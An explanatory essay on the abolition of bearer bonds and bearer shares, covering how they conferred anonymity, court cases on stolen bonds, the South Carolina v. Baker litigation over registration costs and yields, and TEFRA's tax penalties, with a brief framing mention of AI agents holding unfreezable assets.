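# The Abolition of Bearer Bonds and Bearer Shares, and What It Suggests for Assets Held by AI Agents

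## What a bearer security is and why its owner cannot be found

A bearer security is a bond or share that belongs to whoever possesses the certificate. Nobody keeps a list of owners. The holder sells it by handing over the certificate, as one would a banknote, and the buyer signs nothing. With a registered security, the issuer (the government or company that sold it) or a firm acting for the issuer keeps a list of owners, and ownership of record changes only when someone changes that list.

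American states and cities issued almost all of their bonds in bearer form until the middle of 1983, according to *Report of Special Master* (Roberts, 1987). Samuel Roberts was the fact-finder whom the U.S. Supreme Court appointed when South Carolina sued over the federal law that ended the practice. From the 1980s on, governments got rid of most bearer bonds and bearer shares, mainly because tax inspectors and police could not work out who held them. This history is somewhat relevant to a newer worry, that an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps with tools, possibly payment tools) might hold assets that nobody can freeze. The strength of the parallel depends on exactly what a bearer bond put out of a government's reach, which is less than the word "untraceable" suggests.

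### One bond, twice

Suppose a city borrows in 1970 by selling twenty-year bearer bonds. It sells the whole issue to an underwriter, which is a bank or dealer that resells the bonds to the public. Each investor gets a printed certificate with a serial number, an interest rate, a maturity date and an attached sheet of coupons, one for each interest payment. Most municipal bonds pay interest twice a year, so a twenty-year bond comes with forty coupons. The city knows how much it borrowed and which underwriter it dealt with, but it cannot know where the certificates are a month later.

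When a payment falls due, the holder cuts off the coupon and takes it to a bank. The bank forwards it to the paying agent, the financial institution that the city has appointed to make its payments. The agent inspects the coupon and pays the bank with money the city supplied beforehand. Banks often charged the investor $3 to $7 per coupon, according to Roberts. The loan is repaid in the same way at maturity, when someone presents the certificate and the paying agent pays out the face value.

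A name might be recorded when a bond was first sold or when a coupon was cashed, but neither record would reliably identify the current owner. The dealer that sold the bond new may have kept sales records, but the first buyer could have sold it the next day. The clerk who takes in a coupon sees the person presenting it, perhaps a regular customer. But the bank collects from the paying agent, which deals with the city, and neither of those two needs the customer's name. The customer may not even own the bond, since a holder can detach coupons and sell them separately. Nor did anyone have to report interest on tax-exempt bonds to the tax authorities, as congressional staff complained in 1980 in a passage that Roberts reproduces. So a good part of the anonymity came from the lack of any duty to keep records, not from the paper itself.

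If the same bond is registered, the city appoints a transfer agent (or does the job itself) to keep the register, and the first investor's name goes on it. If she sells, she contacts the transfer agent, who enters the buyer's name and replaces the paper certificate, if there is one. There are no coupons. The paying agent uses the register to send each owner a cheque or an electronic transfer. At maturity the registered owner is repaid, after handing in any paper certificate. A name is therefore on file at issue, at every recorded sale, at every interest payment and at redemption. The U.S. Supreme Court drew the same contrast in *South Carolina v. Baker*, the 1988 decision that upheld the registration law, and said Congress had apparently singled out unregistered bonds because they leave no paper trail.

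Before 1983, many issuers let investors swap a bearer bond for a registered one on request, but only a tiny minority of investors did. This is weak evidence that the rest had something to hide, because the market was used to bearer bonds and most holders probably never thought about swapping.

### Bearer shares

A share carries votes as well as a claim to money, and it never matures. In Britain, Part 21 of the Companies Act 2006, *Certification and transfer of securities*, let a company issue share warrants if its articles (its internal constitution) allowed it. A share warrant stated that its bearer was entitled to the shares specified in it, and delivering the warrant transferred the shares. Only fully paid shares qualified, presumably because a company can't collect unpaid capital from a holder it can't identify. People usually call these warrants bearer shares. The High Court judge in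 the *Waterside Nursery* case (2022, text published by The National Archives) accepted this label as common but not quite accurate.

As with bond interest, the company could attach coupons to the warrant and pay dividends to whoever presented them. According to HMRC's *Stamp Taxes on Shares Manual*, the British tax authority's internal guide, the bearer could also vote at general meetings if he met certain conditions, while his name stayed out of the company's register. Under a 1908 provision, Irish Statute Book's *Issue and effect of share warrants to bearer*, he could give up his anonymity and become an ordinary member by surrendering the warrant for cancellation and, subject to the articles, having the company enter his name in the register.

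Because a share warrant has no maturity date, its holder never has to come forward to be repaid, as a bondholder does. Someone who uses a private company only to own a house or a bank account, and takes no dividends from it, may go for decades without showing the warrant to anyone.

### Identifying, stopping, reassigning

Calling an asset "untraceable" conflates three things that a government or a robbed owner might want to do: identify the holder, stop the asset by blocking its transfer or payment, and reassign title so that the asset belongs to somebody else whether or not the present holder cooperates. With a registered bond, all three start with the register. With a bearer bond, which has no register of owners, it may be possible to do one without being able to do the others.

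The holder of a bearer security cannot be identified while they keep the certificate or pass it on privately. Identification becomes possible again, at least in principle, when someone asks for payment. The U.S. Treasury did very little for people who had lost bearer bonds, but once someone had cashed in a bond, it undertook to give likely claimants any information it had about where the bond had come from.

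Nobody can block the transfer of a bearer bond in private hands, because there is no one to send an order to stop it. Payment can be blocked, however. Unlike gold or a digital token like bitcoin, a bond is somebody's promise to pay, and its certificate has a serial number, so the issuer can refuse to pay on that certificate. Whether it does so depends on law and policy, which varied by country.

The American federal government mostly declined to stop payment on lost bearer bonds. A federal rule, the U.S. Treasury's *Requests for suspension of transactions in bearer securities* (2006), reproduces a public notice of April 1867 in which the Treasury Secretary, tired of letters about lost bonds, announced that the department would pay whoever presented a bearer bond in the regular course of business and that "no attention will be paid to caveats" (formal warnings not to pay). The Bureau of the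 Fiscal Service's *Information Concerning the Loss, Theft, or Destruction of United States Bearer* (2018), a Treasury leaflet for claimants, shows that the policy was still in force a century and a half later. The Treasury made one exception. If a bond went missing after it was overdue, meaning six months past maturity, the Treasury would suspend payment and let the claimant and the presenter each try to prove ownership. This exception fits the general law on overdue bonds. In *Vermilye & Co. v. Adams Express Company* (1874), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a buyer of overdue bearer bonds takes them subject to the rights of earlier holders.

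Swiss and German law, by contrast, provide for stopping payment on bearer securities. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations (droit-bilingue.ch, *Obligationenrecht*), a debtor may no longer pay on bearer paper once a court or the police have issued a payment ban. The German Civil Code's chapter on the *Bearer bond* requires the issuer to give a former holder the information he needs to get payment stopped. Whether payment on a bearer bond could be frozen therefore depended heavily on which country's law applied, even though the paper was much the same.

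A payment stop works only against a certificate that somebody can describe. A theft victim can do that if he kept a note of his serial numbers, but a tax inspector who suspects a particular person of hiding wealth has only a name, and no list connects names to serial numbers.

### What a robbed owner could get back

Reassigning title was the hardest of the three, because courts protected innocent buyers. The classic American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. Lardner*, from December 1864. On the night of Wednesday 23 February 1859, a thief broke open a fireproof safe in Lardner's Philadelphia office and took three $1,000 railroad bonds. The next day a well-dressed stranger calling himself Dr. A. D. Bates, of Milford, Sussex County, New Jersey, used the bonds to borrow $2,000 from Murray, a Wall Street broker. When Murray asked where he had got them, he said from Mr. Lardner of Philadelphia.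 Murray had never heard of Lardner, but he made the loan. Lardner, who did business at the office on Wednesdays and Saturdays, discovered the theft on Saturday, and newspaper notices appeared on Monday. Nobody saw Bates again, and maps of New Jersey showed no Milford in Sussex County.

Lardner sued for his bonds and a jury found for him. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment and sent the case back. It ruled that someone who gives value for bearer paper before it is due, in good faith and without knowing of any defect in the seller's title, holds it "by a title valid against all the world". Suspicious circumstances and gross negligence don't defeat that title. Only bad faith does, and the person attacking the title has to prove it.

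Lardner's lawyer had argued that investment bonds should be treated differently from banknotes because an owner may look at his bonds only twice a year, when he cuts the coupons, so a thief may have months before the theft is noticed. The argument seems decent, but the Court wanted a test that juries could apply consistently, and it was wary of burdening securities that by then made up a large part of commercial wealth. Lardner lost his claim because a buyer of bearer bonds didn't have to investigate the seller, which was also what made the bonds easy to sell.

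New York's current code keeps the core of the rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Protected Purchaser* (2025), a buyer who gives value, has no notice of a rival claim and obtains control of the security takes it free of that claim. The provision also covers registered securities, but a thief generally has to forge the owner's signature to sell a registered certificate. The U.S. Treasury recognised the true owner of its own registered securities once the owner had proved the forgery.

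The remaining option was a replacement certificate. Under the New York State Senate's *Replacement of Lost, Destroyed, or Wrongfully taken Security Certificate* (2014), an issuer must supply one, for bearer and registered securities alike, if the owner asks before the issuer has notice that a protected purchaser has the original. The owner must also file an indemnity bond, a guarantee that covers the issuer if it ends up paying twice. According to the *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American securities regulator, the bond usually costs two or three percent of the certificate's market value. The U.S. Treasury ran a similar scheme for its own bearer bonds. If someone it had to pay later presented the original, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service required the person who had claimed the loss to refund the money. In effect, the issuer creates a second claim, and a surety company takes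 the risk that the first will turn up. German and Swiss courts can go further and cancel the missing certificate, but neither country's procedure covers single interest coupons.

The United States also tried to make innocent purchases of stolen securities rarer through the Lost and Stolen Securities Program, which FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, dates to 1977. Most financial institutions must report missing certificates to the program's database, and the SEC also requires them to check it when they receive a certificate worth more than $10,000. A bank that finds a match will struggle to claim later that it had no notice. Private individuals who trade a bond between themselves don't consult the database.

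### Vaults and nominees

Many of these certificates stopped moving well before the bearer form disappeared. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, banks and brokers set up depositories, firms that keep certificates in a vault, because carrying paper from seller to buyer had become too expensive. Lawyers and bankers call keeping the certificates there immobilisation. When a bond is sold, its certificate stays in the vault, and the depository debits the account of the seller's broker and credits the account of the buyer's broker. This system is called book entry. In its pure form, there is at most a single "global" certificate for the whole issue, and investors cannot get one of their own.

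The Depository Trust Company (DTC) in New York, by far the largest American depository, held over $99 billion of municipal bonds in bearer form and over $144 billion in registered form on 30 September 1985. Its staff still had to clip the coupons from the bearer bonds. Roberts puts the yearly cost of keeping a $1 million issue there at about $148 in bearer form, $22 as registered certificates and $4.80 in pure book entry.

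A bearer bond immobilised in a depository's vault is still a bearer bond in law, but in practice much of its anonymity is gone. The depository knows which broker's account holds the bond, the broker knows its customer, and a court can send an order to either. Anonymity is reduced only while the bond stays in the vault, and where a depository held only part of an issue, investors could take certificates out.

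Registration doesn't always reveal the real owner either, because the record owner, whose name is on the register, may be holding the asset for someone else. Brokers routinely act as nominees, appearing on the register in place of their customers, and there may be a chain of several nominees. Bonds at DTC are registered in the name of its nominee, Cede & Co. (Peterson, 2021, *Ridding Trust Indentures of Pesky Bearer Bond Language*), so a single name on the register can cover every investor in an issue. To find the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns, controls or profits from the asset, an investigator has to trace the holding through the brokers' records.

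Paper certificates make a register even easier to get around. In a footnote to *South Carolina v. Baker*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that sellers could transfer beneficial ownership of most registered bonds without any change to the central list. The seller endorsed the certificate, typically with a signature guarantee, and handed it over. The U.S. Treasury treated a registered security with such an open-ended endorsement as in effect payable to bearer and, as with true bearer bonds, refused to block payment on it. New York's code, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions*, reserves the term "bearer form" for certificates that are payable to the bearer by their own terms rather than through an endorsement, but the distinction would matter little to a thief. A register therefore gives an investigator someone to question and somewhere to send a freezing order, but it doesn't guarantee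 that the person named on it is the owner.

Governments took about four decades to remove most bearer securities. In 1980 Congress made registration a condition of tax exemption for certain energy-related municipal bonds and, later that year, for housing bonds. The Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act (TEFRA) of September 1982 used tax penalties to extend the requirement to nearly all publicly offered bonds with terms over a year, and states and cities had until 30 June 1983 to comply. An exception for certain bonds sold abroad lasted until March 2012. Countries banned bearer shares one by one. Britain, for example, ended the issue of new share warrants in May 2015. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its standard on company ownership to call for an end to new bearer shares everywhere.

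## Weighing the harm of bearer bonds against the cost of registering them

In South Carolina's lawsuit, both sides had to produce evidence on a question that Congress had settled mostly by judgment. The parties spent about a year exchanging documents and questioning each other's witnesses, and Roberts then held three weeks of hearings in November 1985 and January 1986. South Carolina and the National Governors' Association (NGA) argued that registration made borrowing more expensive and did little to catch tax evaders. The Treasury Secretary, as defendant, argued that it made evasion harder and cost very little. The two sides argued longest about interest rates, where they disputed a few hundredths of a percentage point.

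### Unreported income

Congress took up bearer bonds in 1982, when it was looking for revenue. The federal deficit was growing, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had estimated that people were leaving more income off their tax returns. For income from otherwise legal activities, its estimate of this "tax gap" rose from $29.3 billion in 1973 to $87.2 billion in 1981. Unreported business income outside farming rose from $9.6 billion to $26.2 billion, and unreported capital gains from $2.0 billion to $9.1 billion. For illegal activities, the estimate rose from $1.8–2.9 billion to $6.1–9.8 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court later combined legal and illegal income, giving totals of $31.1–32.2 billion in 1973 and $93.3–97 billion in 1981. These figures are all for income, so the lost tax was only a fraction of them. Consumer prices also roughly doubled over those eight years, which accounts for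 a good part of the increase.

Nobody knew how much of this income had gone into bearer municipal bonds. The NGA pressed the point, and Roberts agreed that no evidence before him showed what share of estate, gift, capital gains or income tax evasion was due to these bonds. Before the law passed, Treasury staff had tried to estimate only the cost of issuing bonds, and only for a single hypothetical issue of $80 million, far larger than most real ones.

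Municipal bonds were also a poor fit for the registration requirement because their interest was usually exempt from federal income tax, so someone who hid one generally wasn't evading tax on the interest. He might have been evading capital gains tax on its sale or hiding income he had never declared, or his heirs might have been evading estate tax. Congress expected the more routine benefit of registration, better reporting of interest to the IRS, to come mostly from taxable bonds.

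For someone with undeclared cash, on the other hand, a bearer municipal bond was close to ideal, as an economist testifying for the states acknowledged. It was easy to carry and hide, it could absorb a lot of cash, and dealers published prices for it. Unlike banknotes, it also paid interest, which partly offset inflation. Roberts concluded that Congress had been reasonable to think such bonds helped evaders. That is a much weaker finding than one that the bonds accounted for a noticeable part of the roughly $90 billion, but he didn't think the law's validity depended on how good the Treasury's evidence to Congress had been.

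### Three cases from New Jersey

The Treasury offered criminal cases instead of statistics. In the largest, from 1984, the IRS discovered that one office of J.B. Hanauer & Co., a New Jersey bond firm, had bought more than $12 million of bearer municipal bonds with customers' cash, most of it unreported taxable income. An earlier investigation led to the conviction of U.S. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher for concealing more than $300,000 of taxable income in bearer municipal bonds. In the third case, *United States v. Genser*, several businessmen concealed over $2 million through about 100 bond transactions in five years, an average of about $20,000 per transaction.

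These cases show that people used bearer bonds to hide income, that the sums could run into millions, and that a scheme could go on for years before anyone noticed, but not how common this was. Together they involved about $14 million over several years, less than one six-thousandth of the unreported income the IRS estimated for 1981 alone. We can't infer much from that fraction, since successful evaders don't turn up in court records. All three cases came from New Jersey because the Treasury's law enforcement witnesses had worked there, and Roberts had no evidence on whether the state was typical. The Treasury also gave the NGA, under seal, an IRS investigation into the use of bearer bonds to conceal income, which might have been more systematic, but neither side put it into the record.

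The states reasonably replied that the brokers in the Hanauer case were themselves dishonest and had broken several laws, including the duty to report large cash transactions. With brokers like that, they argued, a customer could hide income in registered bonds too. Roberts answered that registration forces the evader to commit at least one more crime, because somebody has to falsify the ownership records. This seems right, but it leaves open how many evaders the extra step would deter and how many would use a nominee or buy gold instead.

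Registration was likely to help most once the IRS suspected someone. In the net worth method, one of its standard techniques, the IRS compares a taxpayer's total wealth at the start and end of a period and asks where the increase came from. A taxpayer with bearer bonds can claim to have owned them for decades, and the inspector may have no way to disprove it. Registered bonds usually have dated records of changes in ownership, though a sale by endorsed certificate may not appear in them immediately.

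However, an inspector can't look up a taxpayer's name in one central register of municipal bonds. About 47,000 states, cities, school districts and other bodies issued bonds, each with its own register, so the inspector has to know both the suspect and the particular bond to know whom to ask. Registration by itself also didn't bring the IRS any new reports of sales, because brokers had to report sales of both bearer and registered bonds, and transfer agents didn't have to report transfers. The Treasury's best answer was that registered bonds are harder to sell without a broker, since the new owner needs a guaranteed signature and has to supply personal details to get onto the register. Officials also believed they could require reports from transfer agents if needed.

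### The cost of keeping a register

The states had to change their laws and procedures in a hurry. New Jersey found 47 statutes to amend. Kansas amended 86 provisions and repealed three more. Michigan had required an authentic signature on every certificate, but it authorised facsimiles because each sale now called for a new certificate. New Jersey's Treasurer said the work had taken most of eleven temporary employees' time and hundreds of hours of overtime. The states never estimated a national total. Roberts described these costs as neither trivial nor extraordinary, and they were one-off costs that the states had already paid.

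The two sides ran a joint study of the continuing costs. The Government Finance Research Center collected data from 39 issuers and 87 transfer agents, and one expert from each side analysed the results: Herman Leonard of Harvard for the NGA and Donald Puglisi of the University of Delaware for the Treasury. They found no significant difference in the cost of issuing new bonds, which includes printing, legal fees and credit ratings. The cost of administering them afterwards depended on the size of the issue.

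| Size of issue | Cheaper form to administer | Saving per $1 million borrowed, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| $575,000 | Bearer | $6,500 |
| $1 million | Bearer | about $3,300 |
| $25 million | Registered | about $300 |
| $100 million | Registered | about $500 |

Registration was more expensive for small issuers because transfer agents charged a minimum annual fee. Registered and bearer bonds cost about the same for issues of $15 million to $18 million. A small town borrowing $1 million would pay about $165 a year more for registration. This estimate is probably too high, because the experts assumed every issue would last twenty years and small issues tend to be shorter. The Treasury thought the estimates for the smallest issues might be as much as double the true cost.

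Whether registration raised administrative costs overall depends on whether one counts bond issues, as the states preferred, or dollars borrowed, as the Treasury preferred. In 1983, 76 percent of new issues were under $10 million, the range in which bearer bonds were cheaper to administer, but larger issues accounted for 83 percent of the money borrowed. Small issuers could in principle have avoided the extra cost through pure book entry or by sharing a transfer agent, as Kansas allowed its municipalities to do. The Treasury had no evidence that small issuers had used these options more often since the law took effect.

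Issuers also lost some "float", the interest that money earns after an issuer deposits it with the paying agent and before bondholders collect it. Holders of bearer bonds took longer to present their coupons than registered owners took to deposit their cheques, so the money stayed with the agent longer. Leonard and Puglisi estimate the loss at $1,200 to $3,500 over twenty years on a $10 million issue at 10 percent. About 80 percent of the issuers in the sample got no benefit from the float, presumably because the paying agent kept it.

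Registration also benefited investors, who no longer had to pay banks to cash coupons, received their interest sooner and heard more promptly when an issuer was repaying a bond early. Some of the savings may have reached issuers too. After 1983, underwriters took a smaller margin between the price they paid the issuer and the price they charged the public. The Treasury's witnesses attributed part of this change to registration, but the states' experts disagreed that it had any effect. Roberts thought it unlikely that registration explained most of the change, since general interest rates had fallen and underwriters were competing hard for business.

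### Whether investors charged more for registered bonds

These sums are small next to what the states could have lost through higher interest rates. If investors preferred bearer bonds, they might accept a lower rate on them, and a city that had to register its bonds would lose this discount. A gap of ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) would cost a city $20,000 over twenty years on a $1 million bond, about six times the extra administrative cost. States and cities sold about $102 billion of new bonds in 1984, so the same gap would have cost them around $100 million a year on those bonds.

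The states' estimate of the gap shrank as the dispute went on. Governor Carey of New York told Congress in 1982 that registration could add 25 to 50 basis points to the interest rate. South Carolina put the figure at 25 basis points in its complaint. By the time of the hearings, the states' experts claimed 5 to 15.

It isn't obvious why there should have been any gap. Commercial banks held about 42 percent of municipal bonds and property and casualty insurers another 15 or 16 percent, and neither had any wish to clip coupons. Individuals owned the rest, but mostly through funds or bank trust departments. Fried, Durney and colleagues calculated in *Brief for the Defendant* (1987), the government's brief to the Supreme Court, that individuals directly held only 10 to 12 percent of all municipal bonds. They also pointed out that most large corporations had voluntarily switched to registered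 bonds long before 1982, largely because these were cheaper to handle. Corporations getting a valuable discount on bearer bonds would have had a reason not to switch.

The states pointed out that almost all municipal bonds had been in bearer form before the law changed, and took this as a sign that investors preferred that form. Roberts attributed it to inertia, since no single issuer among the many thousands could change the market's habits. Robert Bowman, Michigan's Treasurer and one of the states' own witnesses, gave this view some support. He thought the market would probably have moved to registered book entry even without the law.

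People who sold bonds mostly said that registered bonds carried no penalty, or no longer did. Richard Tauber of Morgan Guaranty, a witness for the states, asked his firm's traders and testified that the penalty had been 20 to 25 basis points when the law took effect in July 1983, but was no more than 5 and still falling by January 1986. He thought traders had at first been unsure how easily they could resell registered bonds, and had then got used to them. The Treasury's three market witnesses, from Alex. Brown & Sons, Prudential-Bache and John Nuveen, testified that they knew of no penalty, except possibly on some Florida bonds. Two added that traders no longer asked which form a bond was in.

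The state officials gave weaker support to the states' case. South Carolina's Treasurer, Grady Patterson, believed there was a penalty of up to 25 basis points, but he based this on conversations with market participants he couldn't name. New Jersey's Treasurer also believed there was a penalty, although his assistant treasurer had written to him in February 1985 that bearer bonds commanded no premium.

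The states objected that a trader almost never sees two bonds that differ only in form, and that ordinary daily price movements could easily hide a gap of 5 to 15 basis points. This is a fair objection. Traders would surely notice a penalty of 25 basis points, but they could miss one of 5, which on $102 billion is still about $50 million a year.

### The states' matched pairs

Leonard and his Harvard colleague John Meyer compared municipal bearer and registered bonds on the secondary market, where investors resell older bonds. Ideally, they would have compared new bearer bonds with otherwise identical new registered bonds, but nobody was issuing new municipal bearer bonds. They searched the Blue List, a daily catalogue of municipal bonds for sale, for pairs of one bearer and one registered bond with the same issuer or similar credit risk. They found 65 pairs, with 16 for 8 August 1983, 22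 for 31 May 1985 and 27 for 22 August 1985.

The bonds within a pair still differed in time to maturity and in coupon rate (the interest printed on the certificate), both of which affect the yield that buyers demand. Leonard and Meyer corrected for this in three ways. The first, which they considered the least reliable, was a separate regression on each day's pairs. The second was a single regression on the pairs from all three days. The third, which they trusted most, used published yield curves from outside the sample and an assumed capital gains tax rate. Tax matters because someone who buys a low-coupon bond at a discount gets part of the return as a capital gain, which is taxable even on a municipal bond.

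Before the corrections began, all the results pointed in the same direction, and those from the preferred method looked strong. The table shows how many basis points more registered bonds yielded than bearer bonds.

| Correction method and version | August 1983 | May 1985 | August 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day separately, original | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Each day separately, corrected before the hearing | 15 | −0.6 | 6 |
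| All three days, original | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| All three days, corrected before the hearing | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside yield curves, original | 28 | 12 | 13 |
| Outside yield curves, corrected before the hearing | 21 | 12 | 13 |
| Outside yield curves, corrected again after the hearing | 27 | 6 | 6 |

Just before the hearing, Leonard and Meyer found arithmetic errors in the two regression methods. They also found that five of the registered bonds in the August 1983 sample were callable, meaning the issuer could repay them early. Investors want a higher yield on callable bonds, so including these five had made the gap look too large.

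The later correction was needed because the two experts had assumed that an investor who pays more than face value for a bond can deduct the "loss" when the issuer repays only the face value. The IRS doesn't allow this. The correction halved the gap for both 1985 dates, from about 12 basis points to 6. In the original version, the more refined of their two significance tests put the probability of getting such results by chance at 1.5 percent or less on every date. After the correction, the probability was about 12 percent for the two 1985 dates, above the usual limit of 5 percent. A cruder test, which counts only how many pairs favour bearer bonds, still gave a significant result for August 1985. The final version also put the five callable bonds back into the 1983 sample, for reasons Roberts could not discover, so its figure of 27 is unreliable.

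Puglisi and Ingram Olkin, a Stanford statistician, then reviewed the pairs for the Treasury. In three of them, one bond was definitely or probably in a different form from the one listed. Nine pairs included callable bonds, in addition to the original five. Removing all of these left 9 usable pairs for August 1983, 17 for May 1985 and 22 for August 1985.

Registered bonds issued before the law changed were a further problem. Most were small parts of issues otherwise in bearer form, and they sold at a discount because they were slow and expensive to transfer. That discount is not evidence about bonds issued after 1983, when everyone was set up to handle registration. Excluding the pairs with these older bonds reduced the samples to 6, 17 and 16. Neither side recalculated the gap using only the remaining pairs, so its size without the flawed pairs is unknown.

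Another problem is that the Blue List gives dealers' asking prices, which may not be the prices they get. Puglisi and Olkin found two cases in which the yields offered on identical bonds differed, by 75 basis points in one and 22 in the other. The supposed effect of registration was much smaller than either. Leonard and Meyer replied that errors of this kind should affect bearer and registered bonds equally. That may be true, but in such small samples a few odd prices can change the average a lot.

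Even a perfect version of this study might not have measured what the states had lost. Before 1983 bearer bonds were plentiful, so someone who cared about anonymity could buy one without paying extra. After that the supply could only shrink, so a premium on old bearer bonds in 1985 might reflect their scarcity and be a poor guide to what a city would have saved by issuing bearer bonds when they were plentiful.

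The final figures, 27 basis points in 1983 and 6 in 1985, look a lot like the fading gap that Tauber described, but the samples contain so many bad pairs that this could easily be a coincidence.

### The Treasury's studies

The Treasury's main study, by Puglisi and Olkin, was much larger. It covered 4,220 bearer issues sold between January 1981 and June 1983, and 2,377 registered issues sold between July 1983 and April 1985. For each group, they fitted an equation relating the issuer's interest cost to factors such as credit rating, maturity and the general level of interest rates. They then used the two equations to predict the cost of the same typical bond in each form. The predicted cost was higher for bearer bonds across almost the whole range of actual issues, the opposite of what the states claimed.

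Every bearer issue in this study came before July 1983 and every registered issue came after it, so anything else that changed in the market at about the same time would look like an effect of registration. More data would not have helped, because the two groups did not overlap in time. Leonard showed that the effect of credit rating and maturity on interest costs differed significantly between the two periods, and Olkin conceded this. Puglisi suggested that including the market interest rate in the equations might solve the problem, but he couldn't explain how a change in one variable would adjust for changes in the effects of the others. The market rate in each period would also include part of any gap between bearer and registered bonds, which the study was supposed to detect.

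Puglisi and Olkin also tried a matched-pair study, and it was worse than the states'. They left the matching to Standard & Poor's, the financial data and ratings firm, and apparently didn't check it until the states' experts found mistakes. Most of the pairs were supposed to be bonds from a single issuer, the Intermountain Power Authority, but about ten of these came from a different issuer in Georgia. Other pairs compared insured bonds that had the top credit rating with uninsured bonds rated much lower. Coupon rates within a pair could differ by 2.5 percentage points, and the two sales could be five days apart.

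The states' experts corrected the worst errors in the Treasury's study and said the data then showed a gap of 8.5 basis points in favour of bearer bonds. By then the Treasury's own experts had disowned the study. Roberts wouldn't let the states rely on it either, because he thought it was too careless to confirm another flawed study.

He concluded that neither side's statistics could answer the question. He gave more weight to the traders, who would lose money if they misjudged what their customers wanted, and held that the states had failed to prove a gap of 5 to 15 basis points. The states had the burden of proof, so their failure doesn't establish that the gap was zero. The evidence is fairly good that no large penalty survived into 1986, but it can't rule out a small one. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't settle the matter, because it upheld the law on grounds that made the findings on cost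 and yield irrelevant.

Roberts added that the states should lose even if they had proved a gap of ten basis points. The states had given no convincing reason why honest investors would pay extra for a bond that was more trouble to own, so he thought the premium was at least as likely to come from tax evaders paying for secrecy. In that case the city would have saved money at the federal taxpayer's expense, and he saw no reason to protect that saving. His argument is persuasive up to a point, but he had no more evidence about investors' motives than the Treasury had about the scale of evasion. The absence of a premium wouldn't have shown that evasion was rare either, because evaders could buy as many bearer bonds as they liked at the ordinary price while the bonds were plentiful.

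### Convenience, autonomy and privacy

The states attributed the supposed preference for bearer bonds to habit. They described an older, wealthy investor who had clipped coupons all his life and saw no reason to stop. Roberts accepted that such people might exist, but storage, insurance and coupon fees made the habit expensive, so he doubted there were enough of them to affect interest rates. Some people do accept such costs because they enjoy holding the physical bond, and requiring registration was a real, if minor, loss to them.

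The people bringing the case cared more about state autonomy. At oral argument, South Carolina's lawyer, John Linton, told the justices that the state was defending its sovereign right to borrow (U.S. Supreme Court, 1987). He argued that the power to borrow could not be separated from the power to tax, because a general obligation bond pledges the state's future taxes. Twenty-two other states supported South Carolina, but the states found it hard to say what they had lost. One of their lawyers told Roberts, "I don't know how to describe it, but it is a separate burden."

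Governor Thompson of Illinois, one of their witnesses, hadn't known that his state used to issue bearer bonds, and said he would have chosen between bearer and registered bonds on cost alone. The Treasurers of Michigan and New Jersey likewise said they would sell whatever the market wanted. None of the officials could name a project that had gone unfunded because of registration, and total borrowing rose from $83 billion in 1983 to $102 billion in 1984. They objected to Congress making the decision for them. One can reasonably object to that even when the decision is harmless, for fear of what Congress might decide next, but the objection has no dollar value to weigh against the gains in tax enforcement.

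Privacy got surprisingly little attention. A register can be useful to people other than tax inspectors. During Michigan's changeover, someone used the state's freedom of information law to ask for the names of all the registered owners of its bonds. An honest investor might well object to neighbours, salesmen or burglars seeing such a list. Roberts mentions the request among the administrative chores of the transition. The five kinds of cost that the states pleaded did not include investors' loss of privacy, perhaps because the states were suing on their own behalf and no bondholder was a party to the case.

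## Stopping new bearer bonds through tax penalties

Section 310 of TEFRA, passed in 1982, banned only the federal government from issuing bearer bonds. Companies and cities could still issue them, and the debt would still be valid, but the borrower or the buyer would owe so much extra tax that hardly anyone would want the deal. The penalties were many times larger than the amount a city saved by issuing a bearer bond, whether that was five basis points or fifteen, so Congress did not need to know the exact figure.

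### Which debts had to be registered

Section 310 applies to "registration-required obligations", meaning all debts with a few exceptions. It exempts debts of a type that borrowers don't offer to the public, such as ordinary bank loans, and debts with a term of one year or less. Certain bonds sold abroad to foreigners were also exempt until 2012. The Senate Finance Committee, whose bill of July 1982 became TEFRA, also exempted the debts of private individuals. It wanted to keep financial markets liquid, and it noted that the rule would not cover most commercial paper, the short-term notes that large companies sell to raise cash.

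The one-year limit applied to a bond's full term when it was issued, so a twenty-year bond did not become exempt in its final year. But a borrower could sell a twelve-month bearer note and replace it every year. The committee therefore let the Treasury Secretary extend the rule to any type of short-term or private debt that he found people often used to evade tax. Foreign companies and governments also counted as borrowers, but the committee did not override any treaty that exempted interest from American tax.

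### A $10 million corporate bond

A company normally deducts the interest it pays from its taxable profit. If it issued a registration-required bond in bearer form, it lost that deduction for the life of the bond. A company that borrowed $10 million for twenty years at 10 percent would pay $1 million of interest a year. At the top corporate tax rate, then 46 percent, the deduction would be worth $460,000 a year, or $9.2 million over the twenty years before discounting.

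The company also owed an excise tax when it issued the bond. The U.S. Code sets this at 1 percent of the principal, multiplied by the number of calendar years "(or portions thereof)" until maturity. For the twenty-year bond, that is 20 percent of $10 million, or $2 million. (On a literal reading, a bond sold in July 1983 and due in July 2003 touches 21 calendar years and would owe $2.1 million, but the Senate Finance Committee described the multiplier simply as the number of years in the term.)

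A less obvious penalty could fall on the issuer's shareholders. A corporation's payments to shareholders are taxable as dividends only up to its "earnings and profits", the tax measure of what it has available to pay out. Interest normally reduces this amount, but interest on an improperly issued bearer bond did not, so shareholders might owe dividend tax on payments that would otherwise have counted as a return of their own capital.

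Investors faced penalties too. Someone who sold such a bond at a loss generally couldn't deduct the loss, and someone who sold at a profit generally paid tax on the profit as ordinary income instead of as a capital gain. For a top-rate taxpayer in 1983, this meant $500 of tax on a long-term gain of $1,000 instead of $200. These rules affected only people who reported their gains and losses, which someone using bearer bonds to hide money would not do. They probably mattered mainly because they deterred the honest buyers a company needs to sell a whole issue.

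The penalties on the company alone would have been enough to deter it from issuing bearer bonds. If it issues a registered bond at 10 percent interest, its borrowing cost after tax is 5.4 percent. If we discount at that rate and treat the excise as money the company never receives, a bearer bond costs the same only if investors accept interest of about 3.7 percent. Nobody in the South Carolina case claimed that investors would give up nearly that much interest to hold bonds in bearer form.

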